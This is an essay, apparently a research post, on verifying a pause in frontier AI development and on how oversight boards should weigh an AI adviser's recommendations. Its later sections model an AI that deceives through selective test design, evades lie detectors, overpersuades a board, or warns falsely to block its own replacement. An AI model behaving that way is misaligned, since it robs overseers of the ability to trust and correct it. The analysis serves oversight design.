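Auditors can examine a company's records without being permanently based there. To review an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An auditor checking a pause could also compare the chip-hours a company had available with the chip-hours its declared projects used.

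That comparison works better for large breaches than for small ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours in a 14-day wait, and its records leave 2% of those hours unexplained. These 672,000 chip-hours could be breakdowns and idle time. At half of each chip's top speed, they could also supply about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, far less than a frontier training run uses but more than enough for thousands of small experiments.

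Records are also only as reliable as the systems that make them. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. An agreement could require companies to copy important logs, as they are written, to storage that neither their staff nor their AI agents can alter.

Courts can force a company to produce records that it would not show an auditor. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In such a case, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But a lawsuit takes years, and a company could train several generations of models in that time.

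Employees may know about a breach long before any auditor does, but they have a lot to lose by reporting it, especially if much of their wealth is in the company's shares. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In 2026 it fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the firings were justified but expects them to discourage others. All three researchers say the new evaluation terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

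The law only partly protects employees who report breaches. California's SB 53 may not cover an engineer who reports that her company used a model on day five of a 14-day wait, because the wait is a private promise and the model may have done no harm. The companies could fill this gap by contract, each promising not to punish employees or enforce confidentiality agreements against them for reporting a suspected breach to the agreed inspector. The inspector would need to accept reports of minor breaches, since a single barred request that someone notices might be part of a routine practice.

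### Counting chips

Chip monitoring relies less on people being honest. The most detailed plan for it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that building superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

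The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

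To enforce these limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. They would look for hidden chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips can perform about $1.58 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second. At half that speed, a run at the banned level would take

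$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.5 \times 1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about four years. The same chips could reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about two weeks, so an unmonitored group could still do a good deal of small-scale research.

Rival companies could borrow parts of this without a treaty by declaring their data centres to a common inspector and letting it compare chip deliveries and electricity bills with the declared work. The inspector would still need physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage and that owners could probably evade them if nobody else knew where the chips were.

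### Why research is harder to monitor than training

A limit on chips slows AI progress only as long as that progress depends on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a training run that needs $10^{24}$ FLOP today would need $10^{24}/3^t$ FLOP in $t$ years. It would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, below which the draft requires no monitoring, when $3^t = 100$, or in about 4.2 years. A single good idea can bring that date closer. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

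The draft would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Its drafters call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The drafters believe this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also catch forbidden research when somebody tried to use it in a training run, because the run's code would contain a method that had not been approved.

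That last check would catch only developers who submit their code, and it would miss ideas that researchers saved until the agreement ended. A pact on self-improvement is also harder to check because the researcher may be an AI. An AI system writing experiments for a company's next model looks much like one writing software for a customer. Both involve running a finished model (inference), and it is hard to tell from the chips what the work is for.

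Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan's focus on training is a limitation. They write that once somebody has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control inference, which would be more intrusive. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research suggests that the leading companies are already approaching that point. An agreement between them would probably have to limit how much computing power AI agents may use for research and let inspectors sample what the agents do.

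The draft's authors also acknowledge political drawbacks. Inspections could leak secrets, governments could misuse the monitoring to control their own people, and the United States would give up its lead. Because the chips would still exist, a country that withdrew might build superintelligence before others could intervene. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

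### Developers outside the pact

Even perfect inspection of every signatory would not show what other companies were doing. If Anthropic and OpenAI made a pact, the companies outside it would include other American developers and the Chinese laboratories. Amodei says the American developers are at most a few months behind one another. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

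Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be closer to the frontier. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed it by about three months on average. Once a developer has released one, no agreement can reverse that, and outsiders can use the model to speed up their own research. All of these estimates compare released models, and the leaders may be further ahead with models they haven't released.

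The lag sets a limit on how long the leaders can slow down without losing their lead. Let $L$ be the lead in months of progress at the leaders' normal pace. During the slowdown, the leaders move at a fraction $s$ of that pace and the outsiders at a fraction $r$. If $r$ is greater than $s$, the outsiders catch up after

$$t = \frac{L}{r-s}$$

months. The table uses a six-month lead.

| Leaders' pace during the slowdown | Outsiders move at the leaders' old pace | Outsiders move at three-quarters of it |
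|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | Never |

If outsiders keep up the leaders' old pace, the total delay is $(1-s)t = L$, whatever speed the leaders choose. With a six-month lead, they can stop for six months or slow down over two years, but the total delay can't exceed six months. The leaders can gain a longer delay if outsiders depend on copying them, because a laboratory that trains its models on the leaders' outputs will slow down when the leaders stop releasing new models. Self-improvement could also lengthen the lead. If AI has doubled research speed at the leading companies but nowhere else, outsiders need a year to cover what the leaders did in six months. The lead would shorten again if outsiders stole the leaders' models.

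Some people conclude from such figures that pacing is futile, because once outsiders catch up, the careful companies lose their influence and the world faces the same danger from developers who may take less care. That argument is strong if making AI safe will take many years. Scher and colleagues think it may take decades. They also expect that even if America and China made a pact, somebody else would catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

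The opposing view is that the lead is too short for a long halt by a few companies, but leaves room for short stops with a definite purpose. Six months would be enough for two assessments as long as METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic. Waiting periods would use up the lead slowly. In the earlier illustration, a 75-day wait that restricted only the newest model delayed the next generation by 25 days, so a six-month lead would cover about seven such delays. This view seems right as long as the leaders know how far behind the outsiders are, so somebody must keep measuring the outsiders too.

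To slow down for longer than their lead allows, the leading developers would need China to take part, and the US and Chinese governments would each want proof that the other was complying. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step gave either country inspection rights. MIRI's draft agreement would let each side rely on its own satellites and intelligence services as well as shared inspections, as nuclear treaties have done. It would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and move in stages to a full halt, but a six-month lead might run out before the first inspectors arrived.

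## When the procedure binds people against the AI's advice

Even if inspectors can show that every rival has stopped, each company still has to decide whether to continue its own work. The people deciding will increasingly receive an AI's recommendation along with the test results, and sometimes the AI will recommend the opposite of what their own rule requires. If the procedure doesn't cover this, they will have to settle the conflict in a hurry, with the AI arguing one side.

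### Where the advice and the rule conflict

| | The rule requires a stop | The rule requires work to go on |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI advises stopping** | No conflict | People must proceed past a warning |
| **The AI advises going on** | People must stop despite a go-ahead | No conflict |

The AI's agreement with the procedure is weaker evidence that the procedure is right than it seems. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models AI tools that seek their users' approval and are neither loyal nor hostile to them. If managers are known to favour continuing, such a tool will probably favour it too, so its support adds little evidence for a rule that those managers wrote.

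When the procedure requires people to stop even though the AI advises them to continue, it protects them if the AI is manipulating them, but if the AI is right, they lose time by ignoring good advice.

Ordinary arrangements can have the same effect as a rule to ignore all warnings, even though nobody would deliberately write such a rule. A contract might fix a delivery date. Rivals who fear endless stalling might agree to limit any pause to 30 days. A board that has voted to go ahead might need a large majority to reverse its decision. A temporary stop might lapse because a deadlocked committee could not extend it. In each case, the people who receive the warning have already promised to proceed or lack the votes to stop.

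### A human analogy: the *Challenger* launch

The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how people can decide to go ahead despite a warning. The analogy to AI is limited because the advisers were human engineers, and nobody suspected them of wanting to mislead.

On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints and make them seal too slowly. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier launch, 53°F (12°C). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later heard testimony about NASA's response. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would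 not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected to a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into flight because seals in a booster joint had failed, and all seven crew members died.

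The engineers lost the argument partly because the burden of proof had shifted. A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The evidence was mixed, since hot gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly had no data to quantify the danger. But people don't need proof of disaster to justify a delay. If a disaster would be twenty times as bad as waiting, a 5% chance of it is reason enough to wait.

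No rule required NASA to launch. The boosters had even been under a formal constraint against launching since July 1985, but Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint's faults, then failed to fix them, and finally accepted them as a risk of flying. Past decisions and a tight schedule pushed NASA to launch, much as a binding contract might push an AI company to go ahead.

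NASA's managers also never had to overrule the warning. They kept to the principle that they would not launch over the contractor's objection, and the contractor withdrew its objection, in the commission's words, "to accommodate a major customer". An AI company that had promised to heed its AI's warnings could keep that promise in the same way, by re-prompting or retraining the AI until it stopped warning. The officials with the final say on the launch had not heard of the objection. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched if he had known. An AI's first answer should therefore go to everyone who votes, before anyone has tried to change it.

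### Why advice should not hurt, and when it can

There is a good argument against any rule that makes people disregard advice. Someone who reasons correctly and is free to choose cannot be worse off, on average, for receiving information at no cost, because she can always ignore it. Let $u(a,\omega)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in situation $\omega$, and let $s$ be the adviser's message. Then

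$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\omega)\mid s\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\omega)\big].$$

The left side is what she can expect if she hears the message before choosing, and the right side is what she can expect if she doesn't. The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in 1951. One source of information is at least as useful as a second for every possible decision if and only if someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first.

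The argument assumes that the person being advised knows how the adviser's messages are produced, including how often the adviser would warn her in a dangerous case and in a safe one. It also assumes that she can act on what she hears. A board required by the procedure to continue gains nothing from even an accurate warning.

The messages are less useful if the adviser has aims of its own. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what economists call cheap talk, where nobody can check an expert's claims, and the expert wants a somewhat different decision than the person being advised does. They found that the expert will report only which broad range the truth lies in. Suppose that a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that the AI wants people to treat the model as safer than it is by an amount $b$. People can't trust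 an exact number, because the AI would inflate it. Reports of a range can be credible if each range is $4b$ longer than the one below it.

If $b$ is 0.04, the most informative system has four ranges, which cover 1%, 17%, 33% and 49% of the scale, starting from the dangerous end. An AI that favours going on is therefore more informative when it gives bad news. It can credibly report that a model is among the most dangerous 1%, but the most reassuring report it can credibly give is that the model is among the safest 49%. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, a single range covers the whole scale and the advice carries no information.

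Current language models are more open than this theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a number, a bias and a payoff that rewarded them for pulling the listener's estimate upwards. The models mostly reported the true number plus the bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. At the strongest bias, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt stated how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. They could evidently be strategic when prompted, so their openness is weak evidence about how a more capable adviser would behave. A real company would also not know the adviser's bias, so it could not subtract it.

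An adviser can mislead without lying, by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants a conviction designs the investigation but must report its result honestly. His best choice is a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. She is right 70% of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

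An AI that designed its company's safety tests could do the same. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and the board will continue only if the risk is at most 5%. Without a test, the board would always stop. The AI could choose a test that passes every safe model and about 47% of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the board continues about 95% of the time. Every result is reported truthfully and the board reasons correctly, but on average it does no better than if it always stopped. The AI should therefore not choose the tests on which it is advising.

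In these examples the listener understands the adviser's incentives, so the advice can't leave her worse off, but it can harm someone who misjudges the adviser. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. An AI learns of a trait that divides patients into a group of 60% and a group of 40%, and reports that two-thirds of the larger group need the treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That matches the known total of 40%, so the doctors can't detect a lie. If in fact everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does, the doctors will treat only the patients it harms.

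People may also be unable to resist advice they should ignore. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) recommends advice as a way of leaving people in control, but warns that an assistant with an accurate model of a person could exploit that person's biases. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman's prediction that AI will be superhumanly persuasive well before it is superhuman in general. If he is right, a board may be unable to discount an AI's advice even if it plans to, and a rule it adopted beforehand could protect it.

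### What a doubtful adviser is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much doubt makes advice useless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's next step is dangerous. A disaster would do 100 units of harm and a delay would do 5, so the company should proceed only if the risk is below 5%. Without advice, it should stop.

If the company's AI is sound, it warns in 80% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. If it is unsound, it always recommends continuing. It may do so without any plan to deceive, since *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that deceptive persuasion could arise as a side effect of training on many ordinary tasks. Let $u$ be the probability the company should assign to its AI being unsound.

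Only a sound AI ever warns, so the doubt cancels out of the calculation:

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{warning}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8\,(1-u)}{0.1 \times 0.8\,(1-u) + 0.9 \times 0.05\,(1-u)} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 64\%.$$

A go-ahead could come from either kind of AI, so the doubt stays in:

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{go-ahead}) = \frac{0.02 + 0.08u}{0.875 + 0.125u}.$$

This reaches 5% when $u$ is about 32%. The table gives the risk after each kind of advice and the average cost of four ways of using that advice.

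| | No doubt | 20% doubt | 40% doubt | 80% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after a warning | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Risk after a go-ahead | 2.3% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| Cost of always following the AI | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Cost of always stopping | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of always going on | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of weighing the advice correctly | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5 | 5 |

The last row never rises above 5, as Blackwell's reasoning requires, but a board achieves this only if it estimates the doubt correctly. If the doubt should be 40% and the AI has charmed the board into thinking it is 20%, the board will follow the AI and lose 5.6 on average, more than if it had ignored the AI. The board would be safer writing down how far it trusts the AI before hearing the recommendation.

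With 20% doubt, a rule that always requires a stop loses 0.9 more per decision than weighing the advice would, while a rule that always requires going on loses 5.9 more. All of the 5.9 comes from the one case in ten in which the AI warns, because people bound to go on then face an expected loss of 64, when they would lose only 5 by delaying.

The value of a go-ahead also depends on how bad a disaster would be. A go-ahead from even a perfectly trusted AI of this kind can lower the risk only to 2.3%, because the AI misses a fifth of dangerous cases. If the loss from a disaster would be 1,000, the company should proceed only if the risk is below 0.5%, so no go-ahead from this AI could justify proceeding. If the loss would be less than 50, the company should proceed unless the AI warns against it. A go-ahead can change the decision only when the loss would be between 50 and about 219.

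The example also favors the AI by assuming that its soundness is unrelated to the danger. If the company is asking whether it can safely build a more capable version of its adviser, the flaw that makes the project dangerous could also make the advice unsound. Suppose the AI is unsound in 60% of dangerous cases and only about 16% of safe ones. The overall chance that it is unsound is still 20%, but the risk after a go-ahead is 7.3% instead of 4%, so the company should stop. After a warning, the risk is still about 46%.

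### Heeding warnings and ignoring reassurance

These results suggest a one-way rule under which people heed the AI's warnings but give no weight to its reassurance. Its advice could trigger a stop but could not prevent or end one.

In the example as it stands, the one-way rule makes the AI irrelevant, because a company facing a 10% risk would stop anyway. The rule becomes useful once other evidence has lowered the estimated risk enough for the company to go on. Suppose tests that people at the company have checked themselves lower the estimate to 3%. Going on without consulting the AI would then lead to an average loss of 3. If the company stops whenever the AI warns, the average loss falls to about 1.4 with 20% doubt about the AI and 1.8 with 40% doubt. Even at 90% doubt, the warnings help slightly. The company loses little by listening to an AI it hardly trusts, as long as the AI can only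 make it more cautious.

However, the one-way rule discards advice that could be valuable. In the original example, the company loses 0.9 per decision with 20% doubt about the AI, and 2.4 if the AI is sound. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supplies arguments for both sides. It proves that when a person and an AI face the same kinds of problem, the person should trust the AI with everything only if their values are almost identical. But if the AI can take on problems that the person couldn't, a capable AI with somewhat wrong values may be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do less.

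*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes cases in which people should follow an adviser they distrust. If a prize is behind one of $N$ doors and only the adviser knows which, a person who can open one door should listen whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds $1/N$. A chess player in a nearly lost position should also listen, because they have little left to lose. A company that believed a reckless rival was about to overtake it might reason the same way. But this gives an unsound AI a reason to persuade the company that its position is hopeless, and the company may be getting most of its information about the rival from that AI.

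Fudenberg and Liang instead recommend limiting how much the AI's advice can affect. If 25% of patients need a treatment, the doctors can give the AI only a trait that separates 1% of patients from the rest. A lying AI can then cause at most 1% of patients to get the wrong treatment. When few patients need the treatment and the doctors are moderately worried about lies, the best design lets the AI's evidence decide in favour of treating someone but never against it. This is the opposite of the one-way rule, because treatment is the risky choice. The doctors already intend to treat nobody, so only a recommendation to treat can help them.

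An AI company could use this method for small experiments, letting the AI's go-ahead decide each one, as long as a wrong answer could do little harm. The method would be harder to apply to the decision to let a new model build its successor, because the company can't try 1% of that decision separately.

Better lie detection would do more to weaken the case for the one-way rule. Anthropic tested detectors on models it had trained to lie, and its best method rated a lie as more suspicious than a true statement in about 88% of comparisons. Such a detector might catch 80% of lies while flagging 20% of true statements. Suppose an unsound AI knows when a step is dangerous, so it is lying if it gives that step the go-ahead. With 40% doubt, the risk after a go-ahead that passes the detector is about 2.5%, low enough that the company could proceed.

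That depends on the detector still working against an AI that may have learned to defeat it. Cundy's *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* reports that training a model against a lie detector can produce either an honest model or one that deceives in 80% of its responses, depending critically on the detector's accuracy. If the AI's lies pass the detector as easily as its true statements, the risk after a go-ahead returns to 5.6%. Until developers can show that detectors work against capable models trying to evade them, the one-way rule seems the better choice for the largest decisions.

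A good track record can't settle the matter either. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes an AI agent that may be more or less honest and able, and that gains both from winning a task now and from its reputation later. Economists have long known that a dishonest party in this position can profit by imitating an honest one. An AI that gave sound warnings about a hundred minor issues would look the same whether it was trustworthy or was saving its influence for the one decision that mattered to it.

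### When a warning serves the AI

A warning is strong evidence in the example because the example assumes that an unsound AI never gives one. But an AI might want to prevent the company from building its replacement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it. A less powerful system could try to delay them by warning that its successor was dangerous.

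Suppose that the unsound AI always warns. With 20% doubt, a warning comes in 30% of cases, and the risk after one is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.84}{0.1 \times 0.84 + 0.9 \times 0.24} = 28\%.$$

That is less than half of 64%, but still far above the 5% at which the company should stop. Only a sound AI would now give a go-ahead, so a go-ahead lowers the risk to 2.3% however much the company doubts the AI. The company should therefore trust advice that an unsound AI would be unlikely to give. If the company thinks an unsound AI is equally likely to lean either way, a 20% chance that the AI is unsound leaves the risk at 37% after a warning and about 3.3% after a go-ahead.

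An AI that always warns of danger matters more when people would otherwise have gone ahead. If they estimate the danger at 3% from their own evidence, a warning raises that estimate to about 10% when they see a 20% chance that the AI always warns, but only to 5% when they see a 50% chance. Above 50%, they should ignore the warning. A rule that made them heed it anyway would let the AI block its own replacement.

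The company might never discover the abuse. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an expert who recommends either a risky course or a safe one. Everyone sees whether the risky course succeeds, but only if the client takes it. If people always heed a warning, the outcome can therefore never show that it was wrong. An AI that wanted to appear reliable would have a reason to warn too often, even if it did not mind being replaced. Outsiders could expose some false warnings by examining the stopped project, but they could rarely show that it would have been safe.

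A sound AI's false warnings would also add up. In the example, such an AI warns in 5% of safe cases. If a company consulted it ten times about a safe project, and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one false warning would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Because later reassurance couldn't cancel a warning, people who asked often enough would eventually stop almost every project. The rule therefore has to specify which AI people consult, when they consult it, and what they ask.

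Developers will be tempted to train their models to give fewer unwelcome warnings. The one-way rule strengthens this temptation because it means the AI's advice can only delay the company's work. Managers could penalise a model for "unnecessary caution" and sincerely believe they were correcting a fault, because they would never see the disasters that heeded warnings had prevented.

Suppose that this training halves how often a sound AI warns, to 40% of dangerous cases and 2.5% of safe ones. A warning still means a 64% risk, so the AI's warnings seem as reliable as before. But even if people have no doubt about the AI, the risk after a go-ahead rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. A go-ahead would no longer justify continuing, and people who checked only the accuracy of the warnings would not notice. An independent tester would have to give the AI cases already known to be dangerous and count how many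 it missed. The people who want the project to continue should also not control how the advising AI is trained.

### Counting evidence instead of assurances

The one-way rule wastes much less if people distinguish the AI's unsupported claims from evidence they can check. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks unstructured conversation, in which people ask for little proof or sourcing, as the least trustworthy kind of communication with an AI. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes research on advisers who can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because others can verify what they disclose. People can treat a missing result from such an adviser as bad news.

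Under such a rule, the AI's assurance that the new model is safe would count for nothing, but the AI could point out a flaw in the test that triggered the stop. If human researchers repeated the test without the flaw and the model passed, their result would count in full. The AI would still have influenced the decision by choosing what to point out. People could limit that influence by setting the list of tests beforehand and requiring the results of all of them. The rule works only while people can follow the evidence, so a proof that no human could check would have to count as an assurance.

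The company can also control when people hear the AI's advice. In the chess experiment that Miller and colleagues propose, the player chooses a move before hearing the adviser, and can then either keep that move or switch to one the adviser suggests. A committee could likewise record its votes before reading the AI's recommendation. Anyone who then switched from "stop" to "go" would have to explain why, and later reviewers could measure how often the recommendation changed votes in that direction.

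Two AIs could also argue opposite sides in front of the committee, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) explores how people might get useful advice by controlling the form of the interaction, without changing what the AI wants. Debate is less likely to help if both AIs are copies of the same model and neither wants to reveal a flaw they share. Miller and colleagues also note that a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can, so listeners can't identify the honest side from its manner alone.

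None of these measures helps people who have promised to proceed regardless of what the AI tells them. Contracts and schedules therefore need a term that suspends the deadline when the AI gives a warning, long enough for people to examine its reasons. The suspension should have a fixed length, and repeating the warning without new evidence should not renew it, so that an AI trying to delay its replacement would gain only a few weeks.

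## Changing or overriding the rule once it is in force

Suspending a deadline is a small departure from a rule, and the designer has to decide how many others to allow. A rule that allows none can force people to do something everyone can see is wrong. Suppose a company must stop all training after a failed test, and criminals then attack hospitals by exploiting a flaw in a model the company already sells. The company can repair the flaw only by training the model further, which the rule forbids. If an ordinary vote could set the rule aside, the company could make the repair, but it could also restart its most profitable project whenever the stop became inconvenient.

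### Exits that cost something

Governments have faced this problem with inflation. A government that doesn't trust itself to keep prices stable can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Prices then rise more slowly, but the banker may do too little when a severe shock puts people out of work. One solution is to let the government dismiss the banker, but only if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker keeps to the strict policy. In an extreme crisis the government would accept it, and the banker, who knows this, relaxes the policy without having to be dismissed.

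The penalty for overriding a rule can be non-financial. Lohmann, a political economist, attributes the strength of monetary institutions to audience costs, the damage leaders suffer when the people watching punish them for going back on a commitment. Some breaches ruin an institution's credibility, while others do little harm because nobody notices or cares. A company that could override its stopping rule in private would avoid this punishment.

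An exit can also help cause the emergency it was meant for. If a country fixes its exchange rate but keeps the right to devalue, traders who expect a devaluation will sell its currency. Defending the rate can then become so expensive that the government gives up a rate it could otherwise have held. The same could happen in a joint pause between developers. If rivals expect a company to use its exit, they will prepare to race, which gives the company a good reason to leave.

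Trade agreements have long contained escape clauses, which let a country suspend a trade concession without breaking the agreement if it accepts a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) study these clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the escape clause had to negotiate compensation for the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent barriers against its own goods. It could later return to the agreement with its reputation intact. If the penalty is too light, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too heavy, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because countries bargain less fiercely over terms they can later suspend.

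An example with invented numbers shows how putting a price on overrides can work. Suppose that in nine stops out of ten, a company would gain 5 by recklessly continuing, and that the tenth stop is a mistake that would make the company lose 30. If the price of an override is 3, the company will override every stop. If the price is 40, it will never override. At any price between 5 and 30, it will override only the mistaken stop.

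But the gain from racing may grow as AI systems take over more of the research. If that gain rises to 50, a reckless company will pay more to escape than a company with a genuine emergency, so any price that deters the first will also deter the second. The procedure must therefore examine the company's reasons as well as charge for the exit. Trade law already does this to some extent by requiring evidence that imports have injured an industry.

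Companies will also look for easier ways around the rule than overriding it. Governments that wanted to protect an industry often accused foreign firms of unfair trade instead of using the escape clause, which required compensation. An AI company's easiest way around its rule would probably be to reinterpret it, so reinterpretation should be as difficult as an override.

### Patients who bind themselves

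In psychiatry, people sometimes bind themselves against their own later wishes. In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well states which treatments she wants or refuses if she later becomes too ill to decide. In the strongest form, often called a Ulysses contract, she asks doctors to treat her even if she objects at the time. A woman with bipolar disorder might sign one because she knows from experience that when she becomes manic she will feel wonderful, refuse help and spend her savings.

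Washington State lets patients choose in advance whether they may revoke a directive while they lack the capacity to understand and weigh the decision. It also caps the hospital stay they can agree to in advance at 14 days. When Tania Gergel and colleagues asked people with bipolar disorder in Britain about binding themselves with such directives, 82% of the 565 who explained their views were in favour. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

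Critics reply that the person who objects is the one who will have to undergo the treatment. She may have learned something since she signed, such as how bad a drug's side effects are, and doctors may be too quick to treat her refusal as a symptom. For this reason, the law usually requires a separate finding that she lacks capacity, which a change of mind is not enough to establish.

The dispute also arises when a patient has refused treatment in advance. Vermont let courts override such refusals for psychiatric patients committed to the state's care, but not for other patients. A federal appeals court ruled in *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003) that this was unlawful discrimination.

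When an oversight committee wants to abandon its rule after consulting an AI, the members may have learned something important, or the AI may have manipulated them. They would vote the same way in either case, but the procedure can test whether they would reach the same conclusion from evidence that the AI did not supply.

The comparison with patients is weaker when the committee's membership changes, because a patient signed her own directive, while a new director may be bound by a rule that only her predecessors chose. That is a reason to let the committee change the rule through a slow, open procedure, but not to let it drop the rule during a crisis.

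### How an AI can weaken a rule that nobody breaks

An AI adviser could get an override passed just by arguing for it persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive recent models are, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

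The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

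The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly 50 words every minute and a half, about as brief and slow as the debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders made false claims. In another experiment, an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity and raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

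Committee members would differ from these participants, who were online volunteers with little at stake and heard from only one side. Members would usually know more about the issue, but the AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among better informed participants (5.4 points) than among less informed ones (7.0 points).

A committee could copy the restriction that worked by allowing the AI one short written recommendation and giving members time to check every claim in it. Waiting without checking may not be enough. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but the experiments did not measure it after two weeks.

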